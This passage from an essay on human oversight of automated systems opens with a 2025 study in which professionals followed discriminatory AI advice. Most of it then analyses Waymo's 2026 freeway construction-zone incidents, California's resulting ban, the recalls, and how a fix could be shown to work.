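*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports his doubts about what people can do. In an experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, some said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests they did not meet Sterz and colleagues'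 last condition, intentions that suit the role. A remote assistant whose employer measures speed may face a similar conflict.

The 2026 West Point study is more encouraging because its cadets were much less likely than the public to follow wrong advice. The two studies are evidence against the strongest version of Green's claim, that people cannot oversee these systems. They support his narrower demand for evidence that a particular group can oversee a system before anyone relies on that group to do it. A law could require such evidence and still rely on human oversight.

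### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Regulators can also restrict what a robot may do, which leaves fewer situations for a person to handle. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026.

Waymo had been carrying the public on freeways for about a year. According to the company's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Elliot Slade, a passenger on Highway 101 that month, recalled in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) that the car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away".

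Waymo told NHTSA that its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving after both sets of incidents. In June it recalled 3,871 cars and installed software that was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it detected a possible one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

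The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes, Rivers reports. The company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the risk, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

These three were probably the cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that incident to 5 November, before the update. But Rivers gives 9 November for the last three entries, which fits better with KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which on 17 November placed the incident in the previous week. If 9 November is right, the incident happened after the update, which failed to prevent it in its first serious test.

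There were 24 known entries between April and November, and at least 15 came in groups of three or more on a single day. This looks like a common-cause failure, since cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same set of cones, while one human driver misreading a closure doesn't cause the next driver to misread it.

The day after the Burlingame incident, by Rivers's account, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow traffic by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody can pass. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that this creates a gap in which crews can clear debris or deal with a crash. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer stopped it from getting past by swerving a patrol car in front of it to make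 it slow down.

#### The regulator's reasons and Waymo's reply

The DMV called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited repeated entries into zones where people and equipment were working, including some after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. KQED reports that the traffic break also contributed to the decision. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless-testing permit.

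Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also stopped freeway driving in its other markets, but rides on city streets continued. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the cars had used freeways: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

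On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its whole fleet. One concerned police officers directing traffic, and Waymo had already finished the update for it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer. The other recall, for closed freeway lanes, still had no permanent remedy on 30 November, so Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways.

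#### What remote staff could have done

Neither the DMV's stated reasons nor Waymo's public replies mention remote assistants in the November incidents. It is unknown whether any of the cars requested help or whether anyone tried to stop them. The June recall report does list operational changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone, but it does not explain what the assistants can do.

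Even a good assistant would probably have come too late to prevent these entries into closed lanes. If a car fails to recognise that a lane is closed, nothing prompts it to request help. If the software detected the error only after the car had passed the cones at 65 mph, the car would travel about 290 metres during a ten-second exchange with the assistant. The assistant might still help the car leave safely, and stopping at once could be the wrong advice on a freeway.

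#### Whether the restriction is a better remedy

A ban on freeway driving avoids these difficulties. The company can enforce it through the cars' route planning, without relying on an assistant to notice anything. Compliance is also easy to check because a driverless car on a freeway is conspicuous. The order affects one company and one type of road, so it is much narrower than China's nationwide halt to new permits.

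The ban's main drawback is that it also stops trips on which nothing would have gone wrong. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, moving passengers into human-driven cars could cause some injuries. But, as with school buses, the company's overall injury record is weak evidence of how its cars handle a rare situation. Workers standing behind a row of cones also have almost no protection from a car that misreads the cones.

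Under the restriction, Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The specialist will have much the same job as Vasquez, so Waymo will need to monitor specialists' attention and perhaps put two of them in each car.

Deciding when to lift the ban may be harder than imposing it. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has given no timetable. Waymo returned to freeways in June after a correction it considered adequate, so another software update alone should not be enough.

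By a rough calculation, Waymo would need about four and a half months of ordinary driving without an incident to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a new version had cut the incident rate by 90 percent. There were eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November, or about 0.22 a day, so a 90 percent cut would leave about 0.022 a day. If incidents happen independently, the time needed is about 3 ÷ 0.022 days, by a standard statistical rule for events that have not occurred. The cars would also have to drive as much on freeways as before, with a specialist on board, and every entry the specialist prevented would have to count as a failure.

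Testing with staged closures would be quicker. Waymo could arrange cones, signs and patrol cars on a closed course in hundreds of ways, including some its engineers had not seen. The DMV could choose those arrangements, which would make it harder for the company to design the software around the test.

A law could also require companies to set such limits before an accident or a run of near misses. In 2025 Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Stay in Your Lane Act, which would require manufacturers to define the roads and conditions that their automated vehicles can handle and keep the vehicles within them. This would work well for freeways, which are on the map, but less well for closed lanes or traffic breaks, which the car has to recognise before it can apply the limit.
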